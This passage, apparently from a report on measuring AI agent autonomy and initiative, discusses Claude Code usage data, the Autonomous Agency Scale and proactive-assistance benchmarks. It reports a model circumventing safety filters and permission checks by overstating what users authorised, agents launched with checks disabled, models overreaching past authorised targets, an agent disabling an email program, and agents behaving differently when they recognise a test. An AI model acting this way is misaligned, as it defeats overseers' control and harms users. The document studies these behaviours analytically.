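Capability could still be a major cause even though the line is smooth. The graph shows a seven-day average, and users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so any jump would be spread out. The decline after mid-January is better evidence that something else matters, since the models had presumably not become worse. One likely reason for the decline is that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose 0.2% of turns last more than 45 minutes, all run by a few enthusiasts. If newcomers double the number of turns but never run such long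 ones, the share falls to 0.1% and the 99.9th percentile drops to 45 minutes, although nobody has changed how they work.

Run time is also a weak proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model does the same work in a shorter turn, and Claude Opus 4.6 has a setting in which it generates text 2.5 times as fast as in the standard one. An agent may also run for a long time because it is stuck. In 17% of interruptions, the reason was that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much.

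*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an outside study, found a similar pattern in almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Most of the sessions were from Claude Code, where the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters, so the longer turns at the top of the range don't necessarily mean that turns have lengthened for everyone.

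### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

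Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Experienced users are also an unusual group. Everyone in this part of the study had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such people may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start.

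Later figures raise doubts about the value of these approvals. Users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to the August announcement that made auto mode the default. Yet they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. In June 2026, Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips these prompts altogether.

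Anthropic also tested whether people read the prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An agent that must ask before every command may therefore exercise nearly as much autonomy as one that never asks, even though it is permitted much less.

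### When Claude stops to ask

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by asking a question when it could have continued. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, Claude also asked more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get passwords or other access (12%).

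This is useful evidence about propensity, but it doesn't show that Claude asks at the right moments. Some of its questions may be unnecessary, and product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may also prompt some of them.

In outside data, Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. They were surprised that the clarification rate was so far below Anthropic's. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping includes gathering test results, which a stricter count of clarifying questions might leave out.

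They also found that after roughly 46% of prompts, users responded to the finished work with a correction, a rejection or a report that it had failed. Interruption rates don't include these responses. For example, a user might wait 20 seconds for a turn to end and then write "no, the other file." Measuring only turn length and interruption rates can therefore make an agent look more independent than it is.

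### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) instead examines who made each meaningful decision in a session. A model classified the decisions in about 400,000 sessions as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) or execution (such as which files to change and what code to write). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

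In Castelfranchi's terms, Claude had a great deal of executive autonomy. Its 30% share of planning does not measure initiative, because planning includes choosing how to approach an assigned goal. A separate count of decisions that changed or added to the goal would be a closer measure of initiative.

Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average. It took about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions and about 8 when the user kept control of execution. Typical sessions had about 5 actions per prompt for novices in the subject and 12 for experts. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the work. After controlling for the kind of task, its value, the model family and other factors, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step on its five-point scale of expertise, or only about 40% more for an expert than for a novice.

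Both of Anthropic's Claude Code studies leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which probably includes some of the most autonomous work.

### Rating a million actions

For its public API, Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy and risk of 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from 1 to 10. Low autonomy means that the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and high autonomy means that it appears to be operating independently. A risk score of 1 means that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores:

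| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Checking a system's health when a timer wakes the agent | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Watching email and reporting urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Installing bug fixes on live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |

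Most actions were low in risk, while autonomy varied widely. Few groups of actions scored high on both, and Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest were safety tests rather than real attacks. It judged only 0.8% of the actions in the sample to be irreversible, though that is still about 8,000.

As with the email-watching program, a high autonomy score doesn't require much skill, since an agent that sends meeting reminders scores far higher than one that repairs a live application. The scores also mix autonomy with initiative, because an agent that starts on a timer gets an 8 whether or not its instructions list every check it should make.

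Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, so an 8 does not mean twice as much autonomy as a 4. Privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the underlying data to confirm the scores. Where staff could check Claude's ratings, some recorded human involvement that wasn't there. The estimate that 73% of tool calls had a person in the loop is therefore probably too high. But a customer's employees may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

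The sample also counts actions rather than agents, so a coding agent that edits a file 500 times has 500 times as many chances to appear as an agent that makes one large payment. This probably helps explain why software engineering accounts for nearly 50% of the calls.

Humans were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, so people may supervise least closely where mistakes are hardest to spot.

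### Could the models handle more autonomy?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Besides the smooth growth in turn length, its main evidence comes from its own employees' use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

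But Anthropic's models improved during those months. If employees gave Claude more freedom just as fast as it learned to use it, the figures would be the same and there would be no overhang. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded.

Anthropic cites METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 alongside its own 42-minute turns, but warns that the two are not directly comparable because the horizon is measured in human working time. A short turn also doesn't mean that the user restricted Claude's autonomy, since a task such as a one-line change may require only 45 seconds of work.

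A better test would give agents more freedom and check whether the results got worse. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval comes close. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers had caught 13.6% of them. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so differences between them or their projects may explain some of the gap.

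These results are good evidence that developers can stop approving commands one at a time if a second model checks the commands. They do not show that Claude could work without any check. At Anthropic, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, Claude once tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it.

The case for a broader overhang is weaker. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions by how much of the final code the agent wrote. In vibe coding, where the agent wrote more than 99%, the code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. Vibe coding also cost a median of $2.71 per hundred lines, against $0.92 for joint work. Developers may choose vibe coding for experiments in which security matters less, so the agent's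 larger role may not cause the whole difference in vulnerabilities. Still, these results are a reason for users to stay involved even when an agent could finish alone.

People also limit agents' autonomy for reasons that a better model might not remove. *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for adjusting coding agents' autonomy, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at important milestones.

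Reading agents' output also takes time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If human attention is the bottleneck, a model may be capable of far more unattended work than anyone has time to check. Whether this extra capacity counts as unused autonomy depends on whether the work needs checking.

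The idea of an overhang also suits companies that sell agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, promote a similar story. Independent researchers struggle to test the idea because a few AI companies hold most of the usage data, as Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies but collected the data itself.

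### What other products disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index covers many more companies, but it rates products from public documents and so mostly records permitted autonomy. It also includes only products that can reach at least Level 2 of the user-role levels, so it cannot show how common autonomous agents are among AI products in general. Staufer and colleagues divide the 30 products into three types:

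| Type | Products | Usual autonomy levels | User's part during the work | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 | Replies after each turn | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | Few chances to step in | 60% |
| Business agents, once deployed | 13 | 3–5 | Often none, since an event such as a new email can start the work | 66% |

Companies thus disclose the least about the types of product that run most independently. This may depend more on who makes the products than on how autonomous they are, because large AI developers make several of the chat assistants and publish the most about safety in general. A blank field also doesn't prove that a company ran no tests. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

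Across all 30 products, 135 of 240 safety fields were empty. Only four products, including Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent, had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than just the underlying model. Twenty products documented a way to pause or stop the agent, but four that run autonomously did not. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Perplexity's Comet, one of the most autonomous products in the Index.

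## The Autonomous Agency Scale and its idle-gap test

Samuel Presgraves, an independent researcher, designed the Autonomous Agency Scale to describe what a system does when nobody has given it work. Turn lengths, approvals and interruptions, by contrast, describe what an agent does once it has a task. The July 2026 version defines autonomous agency as the extent to which a system behaves in a self-directed way. This includes initiative, but the scale also gives credit for memory, social behaviour and self-knowledge.

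### Levels, dimensions and two sets of scores

| Level | Name | General meaning | What earns it while the system is idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dormant | Does nothing without direct input | No activity |
| 1 | Responsive | Reacts only to explicit triggers | Queuing or storing material for the user to open |
| 2 | Conditioned | Follows preset rules or schedules | Scheduled work, such as a daily digest |
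| 3 | Contextual | Adapts to its surroundings within limits | A fitting response to an outside event |
| 4 | Self-directed | Starts actions from its internal state | Activity that passes the idle-gap test |
| 5 | Sovereign | Sets and revises its own goals | The same test, plus Level 5 behaviour |

A rater applies these levels to seven dimensions:

- cognitive autonomy, or thinking without a prompt
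- temporal persistence, or keeping a memory and identity across sessions
- environmental agency, or noticing the surroundings and using tools
- social agency, or contacting people, modelling their emotions and enforcing boundaries
- creative agency, or making and publishing original work
- self-awareness, or having an accurate model of its own abilities and state
- goal formation, or setting objectives and planning for them

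Each level of each dimension has a threshold test, and a system receives the highest level whose test the evidence satisfies. In goal formation, a Level 3 system adapts its sub-goals to reach an assigned objective, while a Level 4 system pursues long-term objectives of its own. This resembles Castelfranchi's distinction between executive and motivational autonomy.

The rater scores every dimension twice, once for periods when a user has engaged the system and once for idle periods. Presgraves calls these the "Active" and "Ambient" bands. The original version had only one score, which hid that many agents are very independent during a task and do nothing between tasks.

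### Removing every trigger

An idle period is a time when no task, session or conversation that a user started is under way, though timers may still go off and emails may still arrive. An idle gap is a stretch of an idle period with no such events. To reach Level 4 while idle, a system must show activity during an idle gap, and that activity must come from its own internal state.

Suppose an agent sends its owner a digest at seven every morning, answers customers' emails overnight, and at three one morning begins drafting a plan to reorganise the project. The digest is Level 2 because it would stop if the owner cancelled the schedule. The replies are Level 3, since they would stop if no emails arrived. The agent passes the idle-gap test if it still drafts plans after the owner has removed every prompt, schedule and outside event.

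Literally removing every trigger would stop any language model from producing output, since none runs without an input. Presgraves therefore exempts a clock or loop that only supplies computing time, calling it a "substrate", as long as the system's behavior comes from its internal state and can't be predicted from the trigger. A system that follows the rule "Post a quote every hour" is rated Level 2, while one that wakes periodically to express whatever its internal state produces can be rated Level 4.

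### Six systems compared

Presgraves gives Claude Code engaged scores of 3, 1, 4, 1, 2, 2 and 3 across the seven dimensions, in the order above, for an average of 16/7, or 2.29. Its idle scores are 2 for cognitive autonomy, 2 for creative agency and 0 for everything else, for an average of 4/7, or 0.57.

| System | Engaged | Idle | Main idle activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion | 26/7 = 3.71 | 27/7 = 3.86 | Background "thoughts", messages and creative posts |
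| Hermes, a task agent | 17/7 = 2.43 | 13/7 = 1.86 | A nightly self-improvement cycle |
| Manus, a task agent | 17/7 = 2.43 | 5/7 = 0.71 | Scheduled runs |
| Claude Code | 16/7 = 2.29 | 4/7 = 0.57 | Scheduled runs |
| Siri | 12/7 = 1.71 | 2/7 = 0.29 | Indexing by the device |
| ChatGPT | 11/7 = 1.57 | 6/7 = 0.86 | Overnight research and scheduled tasks |

The three task agents have similar engaged averages, and a schedule explains anything they do while idle. A single score would have rated Claude Code well above ChatGPT without showing that both wait for a user or a timer.

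The averages are less useful than the separate scores. ChatGPT has a higher idle average than Claude Code, even though the two score the same on cognitive autonomy, creative agency and goal formation. The difference comes entirely from one point for memory and one for social behaviour. Presgraves warns that averaging treats the gaps between levels as equal and gives every dimension the same weight, and recommends reading the separate scores instead.

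Some of those scores are also doubtful. The Level 4 test for environmental agency requires a system to act "without task prompts", yet the three task agents receive a 4 for editing files and running code during user-assigned tasks. Under that wording, this looks like Level 3, and a score of 3 would lower Claude Code's engaged average to 2.14.

### The rater and the evidence

Presgraves scored all six systems and also developed Airi, the one with the highest scores. Presgraves discloses this conflict of interest in the paper and invites others to rescore the systems. The evidence is also uneven, because Airi's scores rest on about eleven months of interaction, while the other five systems' scores come mostly from public documentation as of May 2026. Documentation can establish that Claude Code has a scheduler, but it is poor evidence of what Claude Code would do if it were free to choose its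 own actions. Even for Airi, the paper does not describe a trial in which anyone removed the triggers.

The result of the idle-gap test can depend on a single judgment by the rater. Presgraves rescored every system on July 7, then raised Airi's idle score for goal formation from 3 to 4 on July 16, citing features that had shipped in June. Without that change, Airi's idle and engaged averages would both be 3.71, and it would no longer rate as more self-directed when idle.

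Developers may find it hard to judge their own systems even when they know exactly how those systems work. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten people who had built or modified AI companions, adding features such as memory and scheduled wake-ups. They understood the mechanisms but still experienced their agents as making their own choices. They had set up the wake-ups, but in their view the agent chose what to do with them. Nine of the ten described their agents as romantic partners, so they may not be typical developers, but Airi is also a companion.

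Using a language model as the rater would not necessarily help. In Szeider (2025), *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, six models rated the same 18 agent histories for signs of inner experience on a ten-point scale. Their scores correlated at only 0.23, and scores for some histories ranged from 1 to 9. The Autonomous Agency Scale is neutral on inner experience, but its self-awareness dimension could lead to similar disagreements.

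### When is a timer a rule?

Airi combines a timer with interrupts that depend on its internal state. Presgraves argues that the timer only supplies computing time, but acknowledges that a rater who disagreed would cap the affected idle scores at 2. If the cap applied to all six of Airi's 4s, its idle average would fall to 15/7, or 2.14, and its lead over Hermes would shrink from 2.00 points to 0.29.

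It would be better to base this distinction on whether the instructions already call for the kind of action the model takes. Unpredictability is a weak test because a model told to write a poem every hour will produce poems that nobody could predict from the timer, even though somebody requested a poem.

Some cases are easy to classify on either criterion. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) used a timer to wake OpenClaw agents about every 20 minutes to carry out seven steps in a fixed order, which is a rule. But OpenClaw's own heartbeat timer is a rule only when the agent has a checklist. If the checklist file is missing, the timer still wakes the agent and "the model decides what to do", so deleting that file could make a Level 2 agent a candidate for Level 4.

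The /loop command in Claude Code is a harder case. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user can enter it with no task and no interval, and Claude then chooses when to wake next, between one minute and one hour later. Claude follows a built-in prompt to continue unfinished work, look after the current code changes and, if nothing else is pending, look for bugs. It may not start new initiatives outside that scope. Claude chooses the timing and the bug, but its instructions include looking for bugs. The user's session also stays open, so a strict rater might not count this as an idle period.

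A user's absence can be a trigger. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work when its user has been away for 30 minutes and picks tasks from built-in routines without further instructions. Removing every trigger would stop this agent, but it has more control over its work than an agent with a checklist.

A rater cannot classify any of these systems from timing alone and needs to see the prompts and settings. This undermines one of the scale's attractions, since its tests are supposed to need no access to a system's internals. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) classified agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by how regularly they posted. It treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign of human prompting. On Presgraves's scale, regular posting would more likely indicate Level 2. *Autoreflection* (2026) adds that an agent may post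 irregularly for mundane reasons, such as replying to a mention or running on a laptop that shuts down.

### Passing with a simple loop

If a loop counts as a substrate, a developer could try to pass the test by running almost any model in one. Szeider did roughly this with six models. As soon as a model finished a response, the software called it again with its earlier messages and a memory it could edit. All 18 runs stayed active for the full ten cycles. OpenAI's o3 spent one run inventing a variant of an algorithm based on ant colonies, while Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophical questions about itself in all three of its runs. These subjects did not come from a user, schedule or outside event, so there is a good case for Level 4.

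However, Szeider's prompt included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore", so a model that did nothing would have been disobeying it.

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave ten models vaguer prompts, such as "Do what you want," and folders of realistic public-service records containing problems to find, such as gaps in the data. Nothing in a folder changed unless the agent changed it. Agents opened the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7%. In most of the other runs, they kept going until they reached a limit and wrote nothing. The share of runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, although over half of Apertus's runs yielded only boilerplate. Most of the models were small or old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones might do better.

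A loop therefore makes it easy to produce activity, but not useful activity. The idle-gap test does not distinguish the two, and it can rate useless activity higher. Presgraves's examples of Level 4 include a system that finds a problem its user has missed and starts working on it. But problems often appear as outside events, such as a failed backup. An idle agent that notices and repairs the failure unasked gets Level 3, while one that muses about ant colonies can get Level 4.

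The test also doesn't reward an agent for deciding to do nothing. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that an agent needs to judge whether to act, ask, wait or deliberately do nothing. In one example, an assistant receives an urgent warning from work, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that its user has not moved for hours. Interrupting the user three times would be a failure, even though the assistant had noticed everything. Developers sometimes ask for restraint too. The heartbeat prompt in *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, part of Nous Research's documentation for Hermes, tells the agent to reply briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. A low idle score may therefore reflect what the developer permits.

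### Do social behaviour and self-awareness belong?

Part of the social dimension belongs in the scale because contacting someone unasked is an act of initiative. Modelling a person's emotions is a skill that doesn't require initiative, since a system can do it well purely on request. Self-awareness has a similar problem. Knowing its own limits would help an agent decide when to act, but that is competence, and the Level 4 requirement to defend "a coherent, continuous identity" has little to do with competence or initiative.

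Suppose a hypothetical maintenance agent, while idle, thinks about a company's software, looks for faults and sets itself repair projects. It scores 4 for cognitive autonomy, environmental agency and goal formation, but 0 on the other four dimensions because it has no social life, creative work, self-knowledge or memory of earlier sessions. Its idle average is 12/7, or 1.71, which is lower than the 1.86 scored by Hermes, an agent that acts only on a schedule.

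These dimensions also favour companion agents. Feng, Xiao and Shen compared the code of companion and assistant agents and found that both used similar memory and wake-up mechanisms, but companions more often used idle time to narrate a life of their own and contacted users for the sake of the relationship. That difference in purpose could raise several of a companion's scores without making it better at noticing what needs doing. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* avoids part of this problem by giving autonomy and sociality separate axes.

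### An independent experiment

The separation of engaged and idle behaviour is worth keeping, and so is the test of initiative by removing triggers, which is not part of METR's time horizon. But an agent can also show initiative during a task, as when a coding agent redesigns a website that nobody mentioned. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) uses a more flexible scheme that records what prompted the work (a user, an event or the agent's own review) separately from whether the user is present during it.

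An independent team could test the idle-gap idea by giving several models the same tools and a copy of a small company's files. Some copies would contain faults that no instruction mentions. Others would have no faults, so the right choice would be to leave the files alone. As in Kozachek and Srivastava's study, nothing would change by itself, except in a condition testing outside events. Their agents stated in 32.4% of runs that they needed an instruction, but had no way to contact a user. The new experiment should let agents send a message or end the session.

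The team would then vary what wakes the agent:

| Condition | What starts a turn | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | A clock | A list of checks |
| Bare clock | A clock | The time, and permission to act or stop |
| Loop | The end of the previous turn | Its own notes, and the same permission |
| Event | A new file or email | A notice of the event |
| Own alarm | A time the agent chose | The agent's own reminder |

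The own-alarm condition is practical because *ReLiveGym* (2026), a test environment for agents that run for weeks, already lets them create and delete their own timers. The condition would also expose a gap in Presgraves's rules, under which scheduled activity counts as Level 2 no matter who set the schedule.

The team could check whether activity comes from an agent's internal state by swapping the memories of two agents midway through a run. If an agent's projects change to match its new memory, the state helps determine them, but if they stay the same, the model and the prompt probably explain them. The team should also repeat each condition with different wordings.

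Raters who had not built any of the systems would judge the logs without knowing which system produced them. They would count correct repairs, unnecessary changes and justified inaction separately, and check repairs against the known faults. Judging quality by eye would be less reliable. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, pairs of people rated how substantive the agents' work was, and their agreement had a kappa of only 0.36.

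The team should compare Airi with an ordinary model, running that model both in a plain loop and inside Airi's scaffold. If the model in the plain loop finds as many faults as Airi and leaves files without faults alone as often, Airi's Level 4 ratings would mean little. If the model does much better inside Airi's scaffold, the credit should go to the scaffold. This is a realistic possibility, since the *2025 AI Agent Index* found that nearly all of its 30 products relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, even though the products differ greatly in what they do while nobody is using them.

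## Evidence on initiative: offered help, overreach and silence

An agent that acts unasked may save its user trouble, waste the user's time or break something. The idle-gap test counts all of these as initiative, so a high score doesn't mean anyone would want the agent to act. Benchmarks of proactive assistance measure more of what users care about, because the best of them check whether an agent helped at the right moment and did no more than it should.

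### Hiding a need for the agent to find

Researchers usually test proactive assistance by hiding a problem in a simulated person's files or conversations and checking whether an agent deals with it. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) introduced PROBE, a benchmark of 1,000 cases in which an agent must search a person's documents, identify an unstated "bottleneck" and choose an action to resolve it. These steps don't test whether the agent leaves things alone when it should.

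Two benchmarks from May 2026 suggest that proactive assistance differs from ordinary task competence. *π-Bench* (2026) hides some of the user's intentions in 100 multi-turn tasks, and it found a clear distinction between completing the task and being proactive. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) has 198 dialogues with 624 points at which the user implies a need without stating it. It also tests whether models add something useful after finishing a task. Six standard benchmarks only weakly predicted how well 16 models did this.

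In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave credit for restraint as well as help. They built 50 simulated lives, each with email, calendar, chat, contacts and wallet apps, a database and text files. Each life contains eight scenarios covering four kinds of need: something missing for a future activity, a stalled activity, a possible bad outcome, and an optional benefit. An AI model wrote the 400 scenarios, and human reviewers sent 111 back for revision.

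Each scenario is a series of four to six events, none of which includes a request for help. In one example, a trip appears in the calendar. The agent can check the database to see what supplies the traveller needs and look for a file on whether it may buy them. It might find enough to justify a reminder but not a purchase.

The tester stops a scenario after one of the events and shows the agent everything that has happened so far. The agent can search the apps and files before it responds or stays silent. Some stopping points come too early or too late for the agent to help. Twenty annotators sorted 8,000 responses from ten models into four levels: staying silent, drawing the user's attention to something, preparing something such as a draft, or taking an action with outside effects. They also judged whether each response was acceptable, and they accepted silence when the agent had good reason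 to hold back.

### More help, worse help

The table shows seven of the ten models, with each figure as a share of the model's 800 responses.

| Model | Stayed silent | Wrongly silent | Acted too early | Did too much | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.3% |
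| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2.6% | 0.1% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.8% | 17.3% | 30.4% |

Too much initiative was a bigger problem than too little. Of the 3,575 responses that annotators rejected, 61% came too early, went too far or both. The two best models stayed silent about 30% of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B was almost never silent, so it was never wrongly silent, and a benchmark that counted only missed needs would have given it a perfect score.

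Pei and colleagues compared two Gemini models at the same 623 moments. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened 29 percentage points more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its share of acceptable responses was 15 points lower. More acceptable interventions added 6 points to its share, but fewer acceptable silences took away 21. More initiative isn't always worse, though. In a similar comparison of two Qwen models, the one that intervened 27 points more often had a share of acceptable responses 14 points higher.

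An agent can also choose the right action and still overdo it. In one scenario, a file authorised a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers", and both models had read this restriction. Qwen 3.8 27B sent exactly those words, while Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning. The annotator rejected Claude's message as excessive.

These scores don't show how often agents overreach in everyday use, because Pei and colleagues chose the mix of scenarios. Only one annotator judged each response, and the annotators had broadly similar backgrounds. People who like frequent reminders might have accepted more of them. The tester also decides when the agent runs, so HALO measures what an agent does once it has been triggered.

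### What a false offer should cost

*ProAgentBench* (2026), which tests whether models can identify when to offer help, includes an example of how step-by-step reasoning can lead to an unneeded offer. A user had several browser tabs open, including a page about Google Gemini, and needed no help. A model that answered immediately got this right. With step-by-step reasoning, the output went from the open tabs to possible "information overload", then concluded that the user needed help. *ProAgentBench* recommends simpler prompting for products where false alarms matter.

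HALO penalises an agent equally for every rejected response, whether it is a reminder sent a day early or an unauthorised payment. Other measures use unequal penalties. The Tool Dexterity Index, which Lassiter and Bent describe, gives an agent one point for the best use of a tool, deducts one point for misusing a tool, and deducts half a point for ignoring a better one. A benchmark of initiative could similarly penalise harmful action more than silence, but the right ratio would depend on the job, since failing to mention a patient's allergy could be far worse than sending ten needless reminders.

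The harm done by an unrequested step also depends on how the user interprets it. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) discusses a series of claims that Claude was silently sabotaging people's projects, especially in machine learning. Users had some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had earlier limited how much Claude Fable 5 could help with AI development without showing them when the limits applied, a decision it later reversed. A user who already distrusts the company may see an unexplained change to the code as an attack, even if the change was meant to help.

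### Overreach in system cards

AI companies publish a system card, a report on abilities and risks, with most major models. In recent cards, they treat unrequested action mainly as a danger. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic separately measures "self-initiated risky behavior", on which the model did better than its predecessor. In its card for Mythos 5, the company acknowledges that the model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions".

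Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes what the company found when it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1. In rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Together, these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

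Anthropic adds that these actions served the user's task and not an independent goal. In Castelfranchi's terms, the model took more executive autonomy than it was permitted but showed no motivational autonomy. This matters for a measure of initiative because an agent can take dangerous, unrequested steps while pursuing the goal it was given.

Anthropic also runs an automated audit to look for such behaviour before release. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, the audit of one model consisted of 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. One AI model plays the user and supplies any tool results, while another scores the tested model on about 30 kinds of behaviour.

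A model may behave differently if it recognises that an audit is a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, tools for inspecting the model's internal state suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model more or less cautious, so the audit scores are uncertain evidence of how the model tends to behave in ordinary use.

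OpenAI has tested overreach by giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they go beyond the authorised target. Fast Company Middle East reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, did so in 48.2% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) report that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in 2026 of agents acting outside test environments.

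The figures of 48.2% and 0.01% are not comparable, because OpenAI's test gives the model a strong reason to overreach in every case, while most of the completions that Anthropic monitored probably offered little temptation. Both figures count only harmful or unauthorised action, so a model that never did anything unasked would score perfectly on both, even if it saw a user's backups fail for a month and didn't tell them.

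### Knowing when to hand over

Sometimes the most useful thing an agent can do unasked is to stop and tell a person that a job is beyond it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) uses a six-level scale of autonomy, from L0 to L5, by co-author Reuth Mirsky. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined parts of a task alone, and an L3 agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a person unprompted.

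On Mirsky's scale, handing over at the right time marks a higher level than acting alone. Feng and colleagues use almost the opposite order, giving an agent a lower level the more it involves its user.

Shapira and colleagues put their own agents at L2 because the agents couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program to keep something confidential. It didn't properly check that the sensitive information was gone. An L3 agent would have told its owner that it had no way to delete the message.

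The same agents often asked for help when they were supposed to continue alone. OpenClaw's timers let them list their next steps and work through them, but they rarely or never did this. Instead, they asked for detailed instructions, and one did so even after an owner had told it to act autonomously. Faulty timers may explain part of this, but after an update fixed some of the faults, Shapira and colleagues did not see the agents use the timers this way without explicit instructions.

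These agents therefore asked too often in some situations and too rarely in others, and a simple count of their questions would not show this. They sometimes handed over unprompted, for example by passing suspicious emails to their owners. The boundary between L2 and L3 thus depends on reliability, so a rater would have to know how often an agent hands over when it should and how often it does so needlessly.

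### Problems that belong to nobody

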